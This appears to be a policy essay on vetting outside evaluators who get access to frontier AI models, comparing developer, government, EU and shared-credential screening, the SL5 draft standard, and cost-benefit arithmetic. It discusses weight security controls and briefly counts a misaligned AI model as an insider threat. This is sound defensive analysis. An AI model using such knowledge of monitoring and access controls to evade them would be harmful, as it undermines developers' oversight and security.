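Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed two further precautions. A developer's employee might watch the visitors work, which would make copying harder but would also let the company see which problems they were pursuing. Evaluators embedded at one company might also be barred from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets when it applies to individuals, but it could be crippling if it covered a whole organisation, because there are few experienced evaluators and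 several companies need them. METR, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that developers match the depth of an assessment to the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This is reasonable, but it leaves developers to decide who is qualified.

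A better compromise would be to treat people the way Apollo Research's agreement treats information. The developer could refuse someone because of a conflict of interest, a proven lie or a past breach of confidentiality, but not because of their opinions. It would give its reason in confidence to one person at the evaluator, and the evaluator could publish how many nominees the developer had refused. Refusing one person in 20 would attract little attention, but a developer that refused the three best-known critics of its safety work would face questions.

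Evaluators can also do part of the checking. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest. If an evaluator enforces such a rule and lets an auditor check a sample of its records, the developer has less reason to ask for each person's shareholdings itself.

### Anthropic since September

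Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". The company's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. The company told Reuters that the two people's account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

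If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could therefore block a report by its first embedded evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Accenture, which owns Faculty, also has a commercial interest in good relations with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. An honest consultant could pass every background check and still work for a firm that would lose money by upsetting Anthropic. Screening individuals can't fix this, so Anthropic also needs evaluators that have no such partnership with it.

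### A recommendation from the government

The US government could vet people without choosing who evaluates a company. This could be part of the help for AI developers described in NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026. A developer might send an agency the person's name, date of birth, passport number and intended access. Officials would search criminal, immigration and intelligence records, then tell the developer only whether they objected, without sharing the evidence.

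American airports already share the screening of workers with the federal government. They send the Transportation Security Administration the details of workers who need a badge for secure areas. The agency checks terrorism and immigration records, among others, and tells the airport if it objects.

If a government agency did the screening, the developer could act on intelligence it would never see, such as evidence that a foreign ministry was paying a researcher. The agency would also have nothing to gain from a flattering evaluation.

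Even a one-word answer can reveal whom the government suspects, though. A foreign intelligence service might have one of its agents apply for access and take an objection as a sign that he was under suspicion. To avoid alerting him, the American agency might raise no objection and watch him instead, which would falsely reassure the developer. Officials could reduce the problem by accepting requests only from companies they know and sometimes warning a developer's security chief in person, but they will not always want to put a company's secrets ahead of an investigation.

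A lack of objections would also be weaker evidence for some people than for others. The agencies may know a lot about an engineer who has worked for American defence contractors and nothing about a researcher who has spent her life in Nairobi, but the developer would get the same answer for both. To vet the German researcher in the earlier example, a developer would also need a legal basis under European data protection law for passing her passport number to an American agency.

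The memorandum's 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026, but it isn't publicly known whether any agency has since vetted anyone at a developer's request. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't explain how the reviews should work.

The most serious objection is that the state would then help decide who may examine AI. Governments buy AI models and compete with other countries over them, so they have their own reasons to dislike some findings. The White House has already told its own testing centre to stop publishing assessments. An official who wanted to keep a critic out of OpenAI could object to her on security grounds, and the secrecy that protects intelligence would also hide the abuse. Developers could ignore the recommendation, but few security managers would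 admit someone the government had warned them about, because they would be blamed for any theft.

American courts might not help a rejected researcher much. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a review board could not examine the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. If a researcher sued over a recommendation to a private company, a court might take a different view, because such a recommendation is not a clearance.

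In some national security cases in British courts, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns, who doesn't see it. An American appeal panel could use special advocates for researchers. The advocates generally couldn't ask their clients about the evidence after reading it, but they could notice that an allegation rested on a mix-up of names or a single past co-author.

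### Vetted researchers under European law

The European Union has gone further in taking the choice of researchers away from companies, though for social media and search engines rather than AI models. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, academics can request non-public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They may use it to study risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

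A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides who becomes a vetted researcher. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Applicants must meet these main conditions:

- They belong to a research organisation, such as a university or a non-profit institute.
- They are independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research.
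- They can keep the data secure and confidential, and describe how.
- They need the data they request for the project.
- They will publish the results free of charge.

The regulator can approve the application and send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing the data would cause significant security problems or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. A platform can therefore object to what researchers would see, but Article 40 gives it no right to reject them personally. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's approval of evaluators' staff has a similar limit.

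After hearing a researcher's side, the regulator can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act doesn't require vetting for that kind of access.

Vetted status has two drawbacks as a model for AI. It can be slow, because regulators have up to 80 working days after an application is complete to decide whether to send a request. That is about 16 weeks, almost as long as Apollo Research's whole placement at OpenAI. Vetting also covers only one project at a time, so a researcher has to apply again for each new study.

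The other is that the conditions hardly deal with theft. The regulator asks about funding and data security, but Article 40 does not require a criminal records check or questions about a second job abroad. This may be enough for data about how a platform recommends videos, especially in a secure environment, but a developer would reasonably ask for more before letting someone copy its weights. The commercial independence condition would also exclude some useful researchers. Those at a non-profit such as METR might qualify, but those at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, probably would not.

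### One check that several developers accept

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. More than 200 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-risk industries and proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers. Both documents mostly concern the evaluator's freedom. Developers would also want a standard for the evaluator's staff, and probably wouldn't trust one that evaluators wrote and enforced alone.

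An independent body could check each researcher once and issue a digital certificate that she could use with different developers. The body would verify her passport, confirm her post with her employer and collect a declaration of outside jobs and funding, then sign the certificate with its private key. When she applied to a developer, its software would verify the signature and check with the body that the certificate had not been withdrawn. The developer would not need a copy of her passport, and the certificate could show that she had no job at another AI company without naming her employers.

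One precedent is the paper Research Passport in Britain's National Health Service, which a university researcher can get if she needs to work in several hospitals. It records checks that her university has carried out, and each hospital relies on them instead of repeating them when it decides whether to let her in. It lasts up to three years. Hospitals still issue their own contracts or letters of access, so the passport doesn't give an automatic right to enter, and a credential for AI research shouldn't either.

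A shared check can misjudge fewer people than separate checks, but each mistake applies at every company. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 2% of honest researchers and lets through 10% of spies. If three developers each run their own check and the errors are unrelated, about 6% of honest researchers lose access to at least one company, but almost none lose access to all three. About 27% of spies get into at least one. A single shared check rejects only 2% of honest researchers and lets through only 10% of spies, but its decisions apply at all three companies.

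Developers that screen researchers separately would often make the same mistakes, because they search the same databases and may hire the same firm. That weakens the case for repeating the checks. Even so, developers should not rely on the credential alone when granting access they can't take back.

### Comparing the three

The table compares the three kinds of screener on the points that matter most to researchers and developers.

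| | Developer | Government agency | Shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Keeps its trade secrets in-house but has no intelligence records | Can use secret evidence without revealing it | Has no intelligence records; holds everyone's personal data in one place |
| Independence | Weak, because it chooses its own examiners | Independent of the company but not of the state | Depends on who funds and governs it |
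| Repeat checking | Each company repeats the search but can also watch the researcher's daily use | Could monitor official records continuously if the law allowed it | One renewal serves every developer, but it sees misuse only if developers report it |
| Liability | Suffers any theft itself; rejected applicants may sue it | Hard to sue; the developer still suffers any theft | Contracts would have to decide who pays for a mistake |

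Liability could stop a shared screening body from opening. A small non-profit could not pay for the damage if someone it cleared leaked a model worth billions of dollars, so it would have to refuse liability beyond what its insurance covered. Developers might then insist on repeating its checks. In California, it would probably have the duties of a screening firm under ICRAA, the state law on background reports. It could limit its exposure by certifying only facts it can prove, such as a person's identity and current post, and making no promise about their future behaviour.

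The screening body would be less independent if OpenAI paid most of its costs, because it would then have the same reason to please OpenAI as an evaluator does. Several developers could instead each pay a fixed annual fee in proportion to their revenue, with no right to withdraw it because of a particular researcher. The body's board could include evaluators, universities and security specialists as well as the companies.

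The shared body, developers and the government could also divide the work. The shared body would check identity, employment and declarations of outside interests. Each developer would add questions about its own competitors. If it refused someone who held a credential, it would write down its reasons, which an appeal panel at the shared body could read. Developers would consult the government only about the few people who could copy the weights of a dangerous model. If the government recommended against one of them, that researcher would not get that access but could still study activations through an API.

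## How much screening for each level of access

Screeners need a rule for how closely to examine each applicant. Hurel and colleagues found in the spring of 2026 that no shared international standard existed for giving outsiders access to frontier models, and that decisions were ad hoc. An article, a draft security standard, a research agenda and the EU's code of practice each contain part of such a rule. All four deal mainly with developers' own employees and contractors, so a developer has to adapt them for outsiders such as a METR evaluator or a university professor.

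### Four attempts to match checks to access

Just Security proposes three levels of screening for employees. The first consists of status and sanctions checks. The second is a review of foreign contacts for people who query unreleased models or run weapons or hacking tests. The third resembles a government clearance and is for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. For them, a developer would weigh SEAD-4 factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

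The middle step comes from export law, because someone running a weapons test may read controlled technical information in the model's answers. This is a good reason to ask more of people who test a model's knowledge of nerve agents. But the middle step also covers people who check whether an unreleased model flatters its users, and it is a weak reason to ask more of them.

The top step has a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues put turning off safety classifiers in AL1, their lowest level of access, so the article, read literally, would give the most scrutiny to evaluators with the least access. It presumably refers to people who could switch off the safeguards that protect customers, and a developer that copies the scheme should say so explicitly.

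The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, starts from the attacker instead. Its name comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 individual professional hackers, SL3 criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 most ordinary operations by the most capable states. SL5 should have a plausible chance of stopping those states' highest-priority operations, which the Task Force compares to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5.

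These security levels describe a company's whole defence, including its buildings, networks and chips, while AL1 to AL3 describe what a researcher may do with a model. A researcher with AL3 access might therefore work at a developer of any security level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft, adds a third scale for people, with sensitivity levels from SenL-1 to SenL-5 based on a person's access to the most dangerous models and to critical infrastructure. At SenL-1, the company runs baseline checks and has the person sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement, then repeats criminal record checks and audits their accounts. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it interviews the person and their referees. It also monitors SenL-5 staff intensively when they use the most sensitive systems, and can restrict what they do after they leave.

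The draft relies just as much on controlling physical access. The protected models run in Red Zones, rooms that follow the US government's standard for handling intelligence material and have no connection to outside networks. People with SenL-5 may enter unescorted. Anyone else, including someone with SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and their actions must be logged. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

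This could help outside evaluators, because a visitor with an escort would not need SenL-5. But it would make some research very slow. Interpretability work needs direct access to the weights, so it would happen in a sealed part of the network called a Weight Enclave, which runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The draft bans interactive coding there. To test a new idea, a researcher would have to submit another program and wait, and she could not do so from her university. The rules apply only to models that a company decides need SL5 protection, which limits their effect on research.

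Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private version of government clearances. They leave open whether private vetting is enough against such attackers. They also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, and background checks cannot screen a model.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) want more government involvement in screening. They suggest extending facility and personnel clearances to AI companies, or using parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The checks would cover people who handle weights, training data, proprietary code, new training techniques or research with national security implications. That last group could include almost anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

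The proposal cites the North Korean workers' stolen identities and Linwei Ding's thefts from Google as support, but both cases are better arguments for verifying identity and monitoring what people do than for investigating their pasts.

The agenda ranks these checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, which sounds more precise than it is. Gekker and colleagues calculated each project's score like this:

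Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Fourteen workshop participants rated importance, and seven other experts rated effort. Researchers counted existing efforts from public sources and added one for the new project itself. Government-supported background checks scored 24.20 for importance and 0.48 for cost-effectiveness, the eleventh-highest score for cost-effectiveness. They appear tenth in the published list because it leaves out a higher-scoring project, on auditing, that was already among the most important.

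The importance scores also depend heavily on a few enthusiasts. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so raising a mark from 4 to 5 adds 90 points. Suppose ten people's marks were two 5s, four 4s, two 3s and two 2s. Their average would be exactly 24.2. If the two who gave 5s had given 4s instead, the average would drop to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness to about 0.12, well outside the top ten. Participants disagreed more about only one of the other 19 projects on the shortlist. The ranking shows that some experts think these checks are neglected and worth the effort, but it isn't evidence that the checks prevent theft.

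The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires less of the companies that sign it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists four requirements in the code for dealing with insiders. One is a background check on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to an unreleased model's parameters (its weights). The code also requires companies to prevent unauthorised copying of the parameters and to limit data centre access to people who need it. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, thinks the code may shape expectations outside Europe too.

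It is unclear how this applies to outside evaluators. Apollo Research looks like a contractor because companies pay it, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and may not count as one. The same code also commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which can include access to a model's internals. A company that took three months to vet an evaluator for a four-week test would be following one part of the code at the expense of another.

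### Where they disagree

The table compares the four documents by type of access. Some cells are interpretations, because none of the documents uses these exact categories.

| Access | Just Security | SL5 draft | Gekker and colleagues | EU code | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unreleased models | Immigration status and sanctions lists | Baseline checks | Ordinary commercial checks | No background check | Little |
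| Prompts to unreleased models, or weapons-related tests | Adds a review of foreign contacts | Depends on the person's SenL; escort in Red Zones below SenL-5 | Possibly a government investigation | None, if the weights are out of reach | Whether a tester who never touches the weights needs more than basic checks |
| Activations or fine-tuning, while the weights stay with the developer | No separate step | Signed code in an enclave; escort below SenL-5 | No separate step | Unclear whether fine-tuning counts as access to parameters | Whether technical limits can replace vetting |
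| Ability to copy weights or disable live safeguards | SEAD-4 factors, questionnaire, continuous vetting | SenL-5, interviews, close monitoring, a second person present | Government clearance or parts of one | Background check, if the model is unreleased | Who investigates, and how deeply |

The documents largely agree about the top and bottom rows and agree least about the middle two, where outside researchers mostly work. Some practical evidence on testers who only prompt a model comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which invited researchers to work with unreleased models after little more than basic employment checks. This shows that a government found such checks acceptable, but not that they were sufficient, since a quiet theft might never become public.

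For access to activations and fine-tuning, the SL5 draft is the most useful guide because it restricts the researcher's code as well as the researcher. A developer could do the same without a sealed building by giving a lightly vetted researcher a research interface that limits what their code can do.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Thieves and spies, like impostors, are probably rare among applicants, so most of the people refused will again be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 is a bad actor, and that a check catches half of all bad actors but wrongly flags 5% of honest people. Among 2,000 applicants, the developer would turn away about 100 honest researchers and, on average, one bad actor.

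Applicants who pass the check are only slightly safer. Each has about a one in 1,900 chance of being a bad actor, down from one in 1,000 before the check. If a developer had only 40 applicants, the check would refuse two honest ones and have about a 2% chance of stopping a bad actor.

This may still be worthwhile if the bad actor could do enough harm. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are bad actors, *s* the share of them that the check catches, and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags. Let *H* be the harm a bad actor does with access, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest researcher, including the research that nobody then does. The check pays for itself when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its mistakes:

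*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

With the figures above, *H* must be about 100 times *C*. The next table applies this to three kinds of access, counting everything in units of one wrongful refusal. The harm figures are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

| Access for 1,000 applicants | Harm one bad actor could do | Harm the check prevents | Cost of refusing 50 honest people |
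|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities through an API | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| A downloaded copy of the weights | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| The same model in an environment that prevents 99.5% of the harm | 50 | 25 | 50 |

The check causes ten times as much harm as it prevents for access to log-probabilities, but prevents 100 times as much as it causes for access to weights. The conclusion about weights holds even if the assumptions are far off. If the check caught only one bad actor in 20, it would still prevent ten times as much harm as it caused.

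The secure environment reverses the result even though the applicants and the check are the same. But this holds only if the environment works as well as the developer thinks. If it prevented only 90% of the harm, a bad actor could still do 1,000 units of damage, and the check would be worth ten times its cost. A developer should therefore test the environment before using it to justify dropping a check.

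The share of bad actors probably also varies with the kind of access, since thieves want weights more than log-probabilities. If one in 100 applicants for weights were a bad actor, the developer would refuse only about ten honest people for each bad actor it stopped.

Developers can also refuse fewer honest applicants by having a member of staff talk to everyone the software flags. Suppose the staff member clears four out of five of the honest people and wrongly clears one bad actor in ten. The number of honest people refused falls from 50 to ten, while the check still stops 0.45 bad actors on average. That is about 22 honest refusals for each bad actor stopped, down from 100. Offering refused applicants more limited access also helps, because some of the research can then go ahead.

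The calculation leaves out people who never apply. Screening may deter some thieves who know about it, which makes it more valuable, but intrusive questions may also drive away honest researchers, as American surveys of Chinese-origin scientists suggest. The size of either effect for AI research is unknown.

### Light, graded or clearance-level screening

Light screening would cover only identity, employer and sanctions checks, perhaps with a question about funding. Its supporters can point to Britain's statistics office, which does not use a standard criminal records check, and to the FBI's check on pathogen researchers, which in 2024 found nobody with links to terrorists or a hostile government. Light screening also takes days instead of months and gives a developer fewer excuses to turn away a critic.

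This argument depends almost entirely on the environment, and AI developers lack the statistics office's established rules for releasing results and the criminal penalties that enforce them. An embedded evaluator who spends four months reading training code will also remember much of it, and should at least have to declare other jobs and clients. Light screening is adequate for a researcher who sends code to an interface and gets back scores, but not for anyone who will download the weights of a dangerous model.

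Graded screening is consistent with both of these conclusions and concentrates wrongful refusals where a check prevents the most harm. If only 20 of the 1,000 applicants in the example wanted weights, a developer that ran the error-prone check only on them would wrongly refuse about one honest person instead of 50. Developers could also borrow the method from governments.

Somebody has to estimate the harm in advance, which is difficult because outside evaluators are often there to find out what a model can do. A developer might grade a project as low-risk and then learn from the results that the model can plan a serious cyberattack. Small pieces of access can also add up. Hurel and colleagues warn that attackers may use access with a low risk rating for reconnaissance. For example, evaluation results can show which safeguards failed, and someone could then exploit the weakness through an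 ordinary account.

Grades are also likely to rise over time. A security manager who screens a researcher too lightly may be blamed for a theft, while hardly anyone notices when strict screening prevents a study. These problems are good reasons to review grades regularly and to let a project's grade fall as well as rise. But they don't justify screening every applicant alike, because a single level would be either too strict for most researchers or too weak for the few who could steal the weights.

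The argument for clearance-level screening is that commercial checks could miss the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service could give an agent a real degree, a genuine job and a clean record, leaving a commercial screening firm nothing to find. Perhaps only a government would know that the man the agent calls an uncle works for that service. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. In 2025 Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes personnel security. If a stolen model could speed up a rival state's AI research by years, refusing 100 honest applicants to stop one spy would be justified.

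This is convincing for the people who administer the weights, most of whom are employees, but much less so for outside researchers, who can usually do their work without being able to copy the weights. American clearances would exclude most non-citizens and take longer to obtain than many evaluations last. According to Just Security, China already recruits leading researchers with no Chinese ties, so rules that shut foreign scientists out of American laboratories could send some of them there. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people.

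Clearances also fail. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames and the Cuban agent Ana Montes both spied while holding them. The SL5 draft allows for this by requiring two authorised people in a Red Zone even when both have passed its most demanding checks. For an outside researcher, an escort and an interface that never releases the weights would probably give more protection than a clearance. The developer could arrange both without waiting for the government.

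### Three facts that should set the level

A developer deciding how much screening to require needs to know what the researcher could take away, what they could change, and whether anyone would see them misuse the access. AL1, AL2 and AL3 are only rough guides to these risks. A researcher with AL3 access through an interface may see little beyond a page of scores, while an AL1 evaluator with a helpful-only model can collect thousands of dangerous answers.

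The amount of screening should depend most on what a researcher could take out of the system, because the developer can't undo the loss. A set of scores usually reveals little, knowledge of training methods more, and downloaded weights the most. The developer should judge this by what the system lets the researcher take, since a contract doesn't stop a file transfer.

The harm a researcher could do by changing a model depends on who uses it afterwards. A researcher who fine-tunes a disposable copy affects no customers, though the developer should still log what they do with it. Someone who can alter the training pipeline or the filters on a public product could harm millions of users. A developer should require a second person's approval for such changes, however well it knows the person making them.

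The harder misuse would be to detect, the more a developer needs to find out about a researcher before granting access. If software can spot a suspicious request within minutes and close the account, a mistake in screening is easier to contain. Logs are useful only if somebody acts on them. Google, for example, had records that could have exposed Ding earlier. Some kinds of access also give the developer little to monitor. A trusted execution environment can hide an evaluator's prompts from the developer, and Hurel and colleagues describe access to the servers that run a model as the hardest to detect and revoke.

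The three facts explain why the British researcher who wants to know whether a closed model recognises tests needs fewer checks to work through an interface than to spend three months at the developer's offices. Through the interface she can take little away and every request is logged, but after a stay on site she could pass on the training methods she remembered without anyone seeing.

If she asks to take the weights back to her university, the developer should treat this as a new application, although her good record through the interface would count in her favour. Once she had the weights, she could remove or change anything in her copy without the developer seeing. The developer should first ask what she needs to do with the weights that she can't do on its own servers, then ask the government for whatever help it can get with vetting her.
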